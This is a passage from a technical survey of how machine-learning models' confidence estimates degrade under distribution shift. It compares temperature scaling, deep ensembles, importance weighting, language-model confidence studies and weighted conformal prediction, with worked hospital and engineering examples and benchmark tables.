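Accuracy and the quality of uncertainty estimates fell for every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on source data and under mild shift but did much worse than other methods under strong shift. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit of ten. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the benefit does not come from size alone. However, an ensemble of five needs five times the computing and storage of a single network.

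The ranking did not hold on data about online advertisements, where the researchers simulated shift by replacing some of the categories that describe each case with random ones. Temperature scaling gave a slightly worse median Brier score than no recalibration (0.391 against 0.385). Ensembles had the best Brier scores under moderate shift, but dropout scored better once the researchers had randomised more than 60% of the categories.

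Even ensembles, the best method, had large calibration errors under severe shift. At the strongest level of corruption, Zou and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.088 for ensembles on ImageNet and 0.161 on CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR-10 images, confidence therefore differed from accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average, and a reader could not tell this from the scores.

### Recalibration with labelled target data

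The surest remedy is to label some target cases and count how often the model is right. If it is right on a share p of the cases at one confidence level, and the hospital labels n of those cases at random, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Setting this to 5 percentage points gives

n ≈ 1,537 × p(1 − p)

That is 139 labels if the model is right 90% of the time, 246 at 80% and 385 at 50%. The earlier model had three confidence levels, with true accuracies of 45%, 60% and 80%. The three together would require about 1,000 labels if the hospital could choose films by their scores. If it labelled films as they came in, it would need about 1,900, because only a fifth of films fall in the lowest level.

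Temperature scaling needs fewer labels because it fits a single temperature for all confidence levels. By the same formula, 385 labels are enough to estimate the model's overall accuracy to within 5 points. The smaller sample works only if one temperature is right for every level, which the hospital can't verify without the larger sample. Either way, the labels come from one scanner and one period, so the hospital would have to collect more after another change.

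Correcting for conditional shift requires labels when the images look no different, because a method that uses only unlabelled target images cannot detect the shift.

### Importance weights and changed frequencies

Under covariate shift, a developer can reuse the labelled source cases by giving each one an importance weight, which is the density of such inputs in the target data divided by their density in the source data:

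w(x) = q(x) ÷ p(x)

Suppose a model is right on 90% of patients under 60 and 70% of older patients. Older patients make up a quarter of the source data and three quarters of the target data, so the model's accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. If the developer gives each older source patient a weight of 3 and each younger one a weight of 1/3, accuracy on the source data also comes to 75%, and the calculation needs no target labels. In practice, people estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and then fit a temperature to the weighted cases.

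The method fails if the source data contain hardly any cases like those in the target data. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) compared two importance-weighting methods with several alternatives on a network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 consists of similar photographs that other researchers collected about a decade later, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of the same kinds of object. The table shows ECE in percent.

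| Recalibration | Target data needed | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8.8 | 22.3 |
| Temperature from source data | None | 4.8 | 16.1 |
| Importance weights, first method | Unlabelled images | 5.3 | 38.8 |
| Importance weights, second method | Unlabelled images | 12.3 | 52.2 |
| Corrupted source images, pooled | None | 4.7 | 15.9 |
| Corrupted source images, matched | Unlabelled images | 4.4 | 10.7 |

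On the sketches, both weighting methods were far worse than no recalibration. Photographs and sketches are easy to tell apart, so the second classifier finds few photographs that resemble a sketch, and the estimated weights become unreliable. Weighting did better on Office-Home, a collection of art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. The networks in that test had already trained on unlabelled target images, which draws the two kinds of data closer together. One of the weighting methods had the lowest average error, 11.3%, compared with 14.0% without recalibration. How well weighting works for a hospital with a new scanner would depend on whether the network's internal features differ as sharply between machines as between photographs and sketches.

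Label shift allows a simpler correction, because the developer only has to estimate the new frequency of each answer and adjust the model's odds to match. Expectation-maximisation does this without labels. It starts from the source frequencies, adjusts the model's probabilities on the target cases, takes the average of those probabilities as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested this procedure on five text-classification datasets. It gave the lowest calibration error for most of the systems when applied after temperature scaling with an extra offset for each class. However, the benchmark created the shift by resampling the test cases, so only the frequencies changed, whereas more than the frequencies may change in a new hospital.

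### Deliberately damaged and deliberately difficult source data

The last two rows of the table show Salvador and colleagues' own methods. They pixelated labelled source images at five strengths and found the best temperature for each strength and for the originals. For a new set of target images, they computed the network's average confidence, found the version of the source images with the closest average confidence, and used that version's temperature. A random sample of 100 unlabelled target images was enough. The simpler variant needed no target images because it fitted one temperature to all six versions together.

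The choice of corruption made little difference, which is useful because nobody knows in advance how target images will differ. The method assumes that shifts that lower a network's confidence equally also lower its accuracy equally. This assumption held fairly well for the sketches, but on Office-Home the matched version had an average error of 14.3%, slightly worse than no recalibration.

Zou and colleagues made the source data harder without altering any images. They selected cases so that the network's wrong predictions outnumbered its right ones ten to one, and fitted a second temperature to this set. For new data, they mixed the two temperatures. The weight on the ordinary temperature was the network's average confidence on the target data divided by its average confidence on the source data. Using a larger network than Salvador and colleagues did, they lowered the ECE on the sketches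 from 15.8% to 10.4%. On photographs that other researchers picked because ImageNet networks misclassify them, the ECE fell only from 42.6% to 38.1%.

Adapting to the target data matters because a fixed correction worsens calibration where the shift is mild. Zou and colleagues also tested an earlier method that always recalibrates on perturbed source images. It reduced the ECE on paintings, toys and other renditions from 13.1% to 2.9%, but raised it from 1.3% to 9.3% on one version of ImageNet-V2. Both adaptive methods detect shift by a fall in confidence, so they miss it when a network remains confident while its accuracy collapses, which is when recalibration is most needed.

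### Natural shifts and unrelated images

Most of these experiments used artificial corruptions or variants of ImageNet. In 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues ran a much broader test of natural shifts, with 420 models and eight image-classification tasks. Models for grading breast density were trained on mammograms from one scanner and tested on mammograms from others. Models for diabetic eye disease went from American images to Indian and French ones, and models for tissue slides went to hospitals that stain their samples differently. Other tasks involved chest X-rays, wildlife cameras in new places, and drawings instead of photographs. The team trained six network designs from scratch and adapted four or five foundation models, which are large networks that others had already trained on broad image collections. They combined five training methods with ten methods of recalibrating after training.

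For single networks, the best remedy was to add photographs of textures to the labelled source images used for recalibration, about one texture for every ten source images. The researchers labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class, then fitted the temperature as usual. This improved calibration under shift across all eight tasks, even though the textures were unrelated to task images such as mammograms and wildlife. It worked at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data. When every recalibration method used the textures, the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant.

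The two-answer example suggests why this works and why it worsens calibration on source data. The model has the same gap of 3 on every case and is right on 90% of source cases, so its source temperature produces 90% confidence. If we add one texture with a 50:50 label for every ten source cases, and the gap is also 3 on the textures, the best temperature produces 86% confidence on every case. If the model is right on 70% of target cases, its overconfidence there falls from 20 points to 16, but it becomes underconfident by 4 points on source data. The textures help, despite containing no information about the target data, because they lower confidence on every case and models tend to be overconfident under shift.

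Roschewitz and colleagues found on several datasets that the methods that calibrated best under shift sometimes had much higher errors on source data. A hospital that applied such a method to one model used on both its old and new scanners could therefore make the scores worse for patients scanned on the old one.

The team built each ensemble from three trained models chosen at random. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members with every recalibration method. Adding textures had helped single models, but it often worsened the ensembles' calibration under shift, notably for the eye images, the mammograms and the tissue slides, and it worsened calibration on source data even more. Averaging the members' predictions already lowers confidence, so a second general reduction from the textures probably lowers it too far.

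Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave lower error under shift than averaging first and fitting one temperature to the result. On source data, the opposite was often true. This again fits the arithmetic of averaging. If each member is calibrated on source data, averaging lowers confidence and raises accuracy, which leaves the ensemble somewhat underconfident on that data. Under shift, this tendency toward underconfidence offsets part of the overconfidence, but fitting a temperature after averaging removes it.

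Foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, both on source data and under shift, with every recalibration method. Size does not explain the difference, because among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. The best results came from ensembles of adapted foundation models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member first.

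Developers who prefer not to recalibrate after training can instead use label smoothing and entropy regularisation during training, both of which discourage extreme probabilities. In the study, combining the two gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks among networks trained from scratch and not recalibrated. On two of the tasks, the combination halved the ECE. After recalibration, the choice of training method made no consistent difference.

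### Where both remedies fail

A study of satellite and aerial images is less encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained only a final layer on top of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud.

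Temperature scaling on clean images did not improve calibration for the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images. Their ECE under moderate cloud was 0.400 before and 0.403 after. Ensembles gave limited help, and for one encoder they slightly reduced the error under moderate cloud but increased it under the heaviest cloud. Each ensemble consisted of five final layers on the same frozen encoder, so every member received the same features. If the encoder no longer distinguishes a field from a forest through the cloud, none of the five can. The members differ much less than independently trained networks do, so this is a weak test of deep ensembles in general. The setup is realistic, though, because developers often share one large encoder to save money.

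The researchers also replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents uncertainty about the function it fits. This change roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off in a milder form.

Pretraining on the relevant kind of image did not help either. Encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images were as well calibrated on clean images as encoders pretrained on everyday photographs, but they were worse calibrated under every corruption at every strength. When the image deteriorated, their features lost as much useful information but changed less, so little in the final layer's input would lower its confidence. Lehmann and colleagues present this as a correlation and note an exception, an encoder whose features also changed little but which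 was the least overconfident of all. Their results do not contradict the finding that foundation models are better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, because they compared two kinds of pretraining.

### Language models

A language model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to its answer, how often it repeats the answer when asked several times, or a confidence score it writes in its response. Recent studies have tested all three under distribution shift, usually with questions that are on a new subject, in another language or more difficult.

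Calibration often improves but seldom becomes good. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tests Mistral-7B, a small open model, on shifted data. Temperature scaling removed only part of the overconfidence, and the model's most confident answers were still right less often than their confidence implied. A method that builds calibration into training brought confidence much closer to accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics problems to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. On science and general-knowledge questions, these models had lower calibration errors than the best comparable method that gives only one confidence estimate, but noticeable errors remained.

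Repeated answers can also replace labels for calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a method that calibrates a model against the agreement between its own answers. Calibrating on one group of languages and testing on another gave a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities, and a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.17. One variant did worse than the raw probabilities when it was calibrated on one kind of mathematics problem and tested on another, because the relation between probability and agreement had changed.

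The most serious negative result concerns resolution. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on three sets of medical questions and used the AUC to measure how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, the model was right 72% of the time and the AUC was 0.78. On specialist questions with ten options, it was right 15% of the time and the AUC was 0.51. Asking each question five more times did not help, because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer, as ensemble members do when they share a shortcut.

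She and colleagues then tried to correct the specialist scores in several ways, and none raised the AUC above 0.507. Some of these attempts could not have succeeded, because rescaling that keeps the scores in order leaves the AUC unchanged, and reversing the order turns 0.506 into 0.494. The failure of the importance weights is more informative, because they can reorder cases. The second classifier could distinguish specialist questions from exam questions, but it could not identify which specialist questions the model would get wrong.

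Five newer and larger models did somewhat better on the specialist questions, with confidence that they stated in words.

| Model | Exam questions: accuracy | Exam questions: AUC | Specialist questions: accuracy | Specialist questions: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
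| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |

On the harder questions, the first three models' confidence lost most of its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The other two models' confidence was close to chance even on the exam questions, so the shift could reduce it only slightly. These figures are rough because each model answered only 200 questions per set, and an accuracy of 96% leaves just eight wrong answers from which to estimate an AUC. Even so, higher accuracy did not come with confidence that reliably identified wrong answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most accurate model on the exam questions, but its confidence was the least useful on the specialist ones.

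### Which methods improve resolution

Every method that fits a single temperature changes calibration but leaves resolution almost unchanged. The source of the temperature, whether labelled target cases, importance weights, pixelated images or textures, only determines its value. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) tested this directly by keeping the model fixed and varying the conditions within one dataset. Recalibration made no detectable difference to how well the scores separated the classes.

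Separate temperatures for different groups can do more. If a model is right on 90% of films from the old scanner and 70% from the new one, fitting a temperature for each scanner lets the doctor see which films deserve more scrutiny. Among films from the same scanner, though, she still can't tell the errors from the correct predictions. Some methods give each case its own temperature, for example according to its distance from the training data. Roschewitz and colleagues tested one of these and found large improvements on the mammograms, little effect on several datasets, and worse calibration in some tests on the tissue slides.

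Ensembles can improve resolution because they lower confidence most where their members disagree. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests on corrupted ImageNet images, temperature scaling reduced the median Brier score from 0.733 to 0.726, while ensembles reduced it to 0.667. Reliability was a small part of the score, so most of the ensembles' advantage must come from more informative probabilities. Part of this advantage is higher accuracy, which is valuable but does not help a reader find the remaining errors. On the advertising data, the ensembles' resolution fell faster than any other method's as the shift increased.

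In the worked example with 1,000 pictures, an explanation that showed whether the network had used the object or the background raised the face-value reader's accuracy from 70% to 82.5%.

Suppose an ensemble of three networks replaces the single network, each member is 90% confident, and there are two possible answers. On the object pictures the members always agree. On the background pictures each is right half the time, independently of the others, so all three agree on a quarter of these pictures and split two to one on the rest. When they split, the ensemble's confidence falls to 63%, and the reader uses her own judgement, which is right 75% of the time. She is right on 90% of the object pictures, about 69% of the background pictures, and 79.4% of the pictures overall. The same explanation would now add only 3.1 points. Without any target labels, the ensemble has provided three quarters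 of the accuracy gain that the explanation gave with the single network, as the artefact hypothesis would predict.

The result depends on the ensemble members making independent mistakes. If all three had learned the same association between background and answer, they would agree on every picture, the confidence would stay at 90%, and the explanation would again be worth 12.5 points.

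## Conformal prediction under covariate shift

Under certain assumptions, conformal prediction provides a guarantee on target data, which deep ensembles and temperature scaling do not. It builds prediction sets whose coverage, the share that contain the correct answer, meets a target the developer chooses, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model's sets will be large. Ideally, the set lists many diagnoses for a difficult film and only one for an easy film, so the doctor can see how far the model has narrowed the possibilities. The basic method assumes that nothing changes between calibration and use, but a weighted version extends it to covariate shift.

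### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Train the model on part of the labelled data and keep the rest as calibration cases.
2. Compute a nonconformity score for each calibration case, which measures how badly the correct answer fits the model's output. For a numerical prediction it can be the size of the error. For a diagnosis it can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct one.
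3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (target coverage) × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, compute the score each possible answer would have if it were correct. The prediction set consists of every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, its errors on nine calibration cases are 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 9 days, and the target coverage is 80%. Since 0.8 × 10 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-smallest error, which is 8 days, and a prediction of 20 days becomes an interval from 12 to 28 days. For diagnoses, a threshold of 0.7 would include every diagnosis with a predicted probability of at least 30%. If the model gave a chest X-ray a 60% probability of pneumonia and a 40% probability of healthy lungs, the prediction set would include both.

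The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, which is exactly when it is no larger than the threshold. In general, coverage is at least the target and, if no scores are tied, at most 1/(n + 1) above it.

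Exchangeability can fail even without a shift. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines from repeated sensor readings, with a target coverage of 95%. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, split conformal prediction covered 96% of cases on new engines. When they picked calibration readings at random, the model had trained on other readings from the same engines. Its errors on the calibration readings were therefore too small, and coverage on new engines fell to 90%. In the worst-covered range of remaining life, coverage fell from 90% to 78%. A hospital with several films per patient could make the same mistake if it picked calibration films at random instead of setting aside whole patients.

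### Weighting the calibration cases

Suppose a threshold gives 90% coverage for younger patients and 50% for older ones. If older patients again make up a quarter of the source data and three quarters of the target data, average coverage falls from 80% to 60%, although nothing has changed for any individual patient.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this with the same importance weights that developers use in recalibration. The weight w(x), also called the likelihood ratio, is again 3 for older patients and 1/3 for younger ones. Each calibration case then has a share of the total weight:

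share of case i = w(xᵢ) ÷ [ w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(new case) ]

The method adds up the calibration cases' shares of the total weight, starting from the lowest score, and sets the threshold at the score where the sum reaches the target coverage. The total also includes the new case's weight, but the method treats that case's score as infinite because it is still unknown.

The table applies this to the scores 1 to 9. In the second and third rows, the cases with scores 7, 8 and 9 have weight 3 and the other six have weight 1.

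| Weights | Total weight | 80% of total | Weight of scores up to 8 | Weight of scores up to 9 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Unequal, new case 3 | 18 | 14.4 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Unequal, new case 10 | 25 | 20 | 12 | 15 | Infinite |

In the last row, the nine calibration cases together have less than 80% of the weight, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer, which amounts to abstaining. This happens whenever the new case has more than 20% of the total weight, which in this example means a weight above 3.75. With a target of 95%, the limit would be 5%, or a weight of about 0.8, so even the set for a new case with a weight of 1 would contain every possible answer. Higher targets need many more calibration cases that resemble the new one.

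Weighting restores coverage because it accounts for how likely each case is to be the new one. Suppose the new case is mixed with the n calibration cases and we don't know which it is. Without shift, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the new case comes from the target distribution and the others come from the source distribution. If case i is the new one, the joint density is the product of all n + 1 source densities, multiplied by w(xᵢ). That product is the same whichever case is new, so the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to its weight. The new case's score is therefore distributed like a draw from the n + 1 scores with probabilities proportional to their weights, and it is at or below the weighted threshold with at least the desired probability. Counting the new score as infinite when computing the threshold doesn't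 change whether the new case is covered, because raising a score that is already above the threshold does not move the threshold.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a similar method for label shift, with weights that depend on the answer. For a move from Mount Sinai to the NIH, calibration films with pneumonia would have a weight of about 0.035 and the others about 1.5. Since nobody knows the new film's diagnosis, the method computes a separate threshold for each candidate diagnosis.

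Weighting also makes the threshold less stable, because fewer cases determine it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size of the nine unequally weighted cases is 15² ÷ (6 × 1 + 3 × 9) = 225 ÷ 33, or about 6.8. The threshold therefore varies about as much as one computed from seven equally weighted cases.

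### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, with five input variables. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data and used another quarter for calibration. They created a covariate shift by resampling the remaining half to favour low sound frequencies and high values of one airflow variable. The target coverage was 90%.

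| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Exact | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Estimated by random forests | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between splits for the weighted method on shifted data than for the ordinary method on unshifted data. The researchers then reran the ordinary method on unshifted data, using only as many calibration cases as the weighted method's effective sample size, and coverage varied almost exactly as much as it had with weighting. The smaller effective sample therefore explains the extra variation.

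They estimated the weights with a second classifier, as developers do in recalibration, and used its odds as the likelihood ratio. This was a favourable test because there were only five inputs and the artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forests sometimes gave a case a 100% probability of coming from the target data, which would have made its weight infinite, so the researchers capped the probabilities at 99%.

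### Estimated weights on harder data

In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) tested weighting on five datasets of drug-like molecules. For target data, they used the 15% of molecules whose structures were furthest from their dataset's average, and they computed the weights from 64 internal features of a neural network. Few source molecules resemble the target ones, so a classifier can produce extreme weights.

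Their alternative, kernel mean matching, chooses weights for the calibration cases without estimating densities. The weights, each at most 30, bring the weighted average of the calibration cases as close as possible to the average of the target cases. By using a kernel, which measures how similar two cases are, the method compares the whole shape of the two distributions as well as their averages.

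The paper proves that the gap between actual and target coverage is at most the sum of three terms. One grows with the remaining mismatch between the two groups of inputs, one reflects how well the kernel can describe the scores, and the last is

(5 + √(½ ln(1/δ))) ÷ √(effective sample size)

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Larger weights can reduce the mismatch, but they also reduce the effective sample size. The bound is too loose to certify a model in most applications. With δ at 5%, the last term alone stays above 10 percentage points until the effective sample size reaches about 3,900.

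The table shows the average gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, for targets from 50% to 90%.

| Dataset | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel matching | Kernel matching on half the target molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutations) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins (entry into the brain) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
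| hERG (heart toxicity) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV (activity against the virus) | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Kernel matching had a smaller gap than classifier weights on four of the five datasets. On the HIV data, classifier weights widened the gap. The last column comes from a selective version that drops the half of the target molecules with the least support in the source data. Its small gaps apply only to the molecules it kept, so they are not directly comparable with the others. On BBB-Martins, coverage was still 21 points off target after this selection.

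A developer can at least check the weights before using them. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) develops a test of whether proposed weights bring the source inputs close enough to the target inputs. The developer can repeat the test as data arrive. It needs no target labels, but without them it cannot detect a conditional shift.

### Coverage is an average over cases

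Suppose weighting raises the threshold in the example with older and younger patients, so that coverage becomes 95% for younger patients and 75% for older ones. Three quarters of the target patients are older, so average coverage is 80% again, as the guarantee requires, but an older patient's set is still wrong one time in four. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) makes the general point that density-ratio weights restore average coverage without ensuring a small error rate for particular inputs. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, no method can in general ensure the target coverage for every input without further assumptions. Giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one can bring coverage for each input closer to the target, but it further reduces the effective sample size.

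Coverage can also differ between large and small sets, even when the average is correct. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and a model with 90% coverage lists both for 40 of 100 films. Those 40 sets always include the correct diagnosis, so all ten errors fall among the 60 films with a single diagnosis, which is correct only 83% of the time. If the model listed both diagnoses for 80 films, the single diagnoses on the other 20 would be correct only half the time. A reader who takes the 90% at face value and applies it to a single diagnosis will rely on that diagnosis too much, even though the model's average coverage is 90% as stated.

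Correct coverage does not imply good resolution either. The classifier in the earlier example stated 90% confidence on all 1,000 pictures but was right on only 70% of them. Suppose there are two possible answers and the developer calibrates with labelled target cases, so that no shift remains. The nonconformity score is 0.1 whenever the model is right and 0.9 whenever it is wrong. For a coverage target of 80%, the threshold is therefore 0.9, and every prediction set lists both answers. These sets meet the conformal guarantee, but the reader has to use her own judgement, which is right 75% of the time. If the screen also shows which answer the model prefers, an explanation that reveals whether the model used the object or the background still raises her accuracy to 82.5%, the same gain as after average recalibration.

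### Coverage is also an average over calibration samples

A hospital normally calibrates once and uses the same threshold for every patient, but the standard guarantee averages over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that, without shift, about half of all large calibration samples give a threshold with less than the target coverage. The shortfall is usually small only if the sample is large. With nine cases and an 80% target, coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points and falls below 80% in about 44% of them.

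The remedy is to aim higher than the coverage one needs. Without shift, adding

γ = √( ln(1/δ) ÷ 2m )

to the target gives a threshold with at least the desired coverage for a share 1 − δ of calibration samples of size m. A hospital with 1,000 calibration cases that wants 90% coverage with 95% certainty should aim for 93.9%. If it wants 95% coverage, it needs about 600 cases, because with fewer the raised target exceeds 100% and the set contains every answer.

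Shift increases these requirements. If some inputs are up to four times as common in the target data, the simplest version of the bound needs 9,600 cases to give an informative set at 95% coverage, and a sharper version needs 1,100. Pournaderi also shows that the largest weight can be misleading. If a group makes up 0.05% of the source data and about 1% of the target data, its weight is about 21, and under older bounds the calibration sample counts as if it were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi's bound depends mainly on the average weight among the 5% of target cases with the largest weights. That average is only 5.2 because most of those cases are outside the group.

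A follow-up paper, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), shows that the error shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to 1/√m for a calibration sample of size m, when the average squared weight in the source data is finite, however large the largest weight is. It also proves that estimated weights can give more stable coverage than exact ones if the developer estimates them partly from the calibration inputs, because such estimates can partly correct for chance imbalances in that sample.

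Coverage can be stable and still be wrong if the estimated weights are inaccurate, because the threshold is then right for a population slightly different from the real one. Pournaderi notes that the calibration data and the estimated weights look identical whether or not the weights are accurate, so no procedure that uses only those can detect the problem. The error matters only to the extent that it is related to the nonconformity scores, so giving the wrong weight to a group that is no harder to predict than the others does no damage.

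### Conditional shift

Weights computed from inputs cannot correct a change in the relation between input and answer. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a model receives the same questions as before but also a transcript in which its peers pressure it. Each question is equally common with and without the transcript, so every weight is 1 and the weighted method is identical to the ordinary one. Knowing in advance which questions would come with pressure would not help, because the weight depends only on the question. Counting the transcript as part of the input would make this a covariate shift, but the paper argues that there is no fixed target distribution from which to calculate the weights.

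If a developer cannot describe the shift, one option is to fix the weights in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound on how much coverage this can lose. Each calibration case adds to the bound its weight multiplied by a distance, which measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes when that case and the new one are swapped. The bound holds for any kind of shift and shows why it is sensible to give recent data more weight. But the distances are unknown, so a hospital cannot use the bound to find out its actual coverage.

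### The engineering benchmark

In October 2026, Lawal and colleagues published a test of prediction intervals under increasing shift, comparing 12 methods on seven engineering datasets with a target coverage of 95%. They tuned each method on source data only and ran it five times in every setting.

The three levels of shift were none (a random split), soft and hard. In most of the soft shifts, the target data came mainly from one end of a physical variable's range, such as temperature, but the source data covered the full range. In five of the hard shifts, the target data lay entirely beyond the source range, so the model had to extrapolate. In the other two, the inputs overlapped but their relation to the answer changed. One involved jet engines with a new kind of fault, and the other an air-quality sensor entering its first winter.

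The table shows average coverage over the seven datasets. The last column is the average interval width under hard shift, as a share of the full range of correct answers.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
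| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal quantile trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
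| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal quantile trees | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88%, answered cases only | 36%, answered cases only |

Without shift, all four conformal methods had coverage close to the target on every dataset. Under soft shift, average coverage fell only moderately, but for most methods it was another 5 to 10 points lower in their worst subgroup. On several datasets, that subgroup was the part of the target data furthest from the source. Under hard shift, average coverage was between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always answer. The average was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two conditional shifts. The researchers found no consistent ranking of the 11 methods, although seven datasets are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

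The methods failed in different ways. Tree-based methods give the same prediction for every value beyond the range of their training data. In the heating data, the source buildings had glazing ratios of up to 25% and the target buildings had 40%. Two tree-based methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the same as at 25%, but the actual average was 25.4. All the tree-based methods that always give a prediction had coverage of 4% or less on the target buildings. Calibration did not help because it had set the margin of error using buildings for which the predictions were good.

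Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the source data, and how much they widen depends on the kernel the developer chooses. With the default kernel, they covered every target case in the ship-turbine data, but the intervals were twice as wide as the full range of correct answers. Choosing the kernel by its performance on source data cut the conformal version's coverage on the ship data from 100% to 54% but raised it on the heating data from 25% to 72%. Across the methods, improvements from tuning on source data did not predict improvements under hard shift.

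Deep ensembles had useful resolution, with wider intervals where their errors were larger (median correlation 0.65), but poor calibration, with intervals that were too narrow everywhere. Rescaling with labelled target cases might therefore repair the intervals, although Lawal and colleagues did not try it. Split conformal prediction had the opposite weakness, since its intervals all have the same width and readers cannot use them to tell good predictions from bad ones.

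The weighted method stayed closest to the target because it abstained on cases that the source data did not represent well.

| Dataset | Hard shift | Soft: effective sample size | Soft: abstained | Soft: coverage when answering | Hard: abstained | Hard: coverage when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Older than 28 days | 38 | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Heating load | More glazing | 12 | 54% | 94% | 100% | – |
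| Power plant output | Hottest quarter of hours | 172 | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht resistance | Higher speeds | 7 | 76% | 90% | 100% | – |
| Ship turbine wear | Higher speeds | 130 | 0% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Jet engine life | New kind of fault | 203 | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | First winter | 125 | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |

Under hard shift, it abstained on 85% of cases on average and on 98% of those that required extrapolation. The answers it did give could still be unreliable. For example, on the concrete data it answered about eight cases per run, and its intervals contained the correct strength in only 67% of them.

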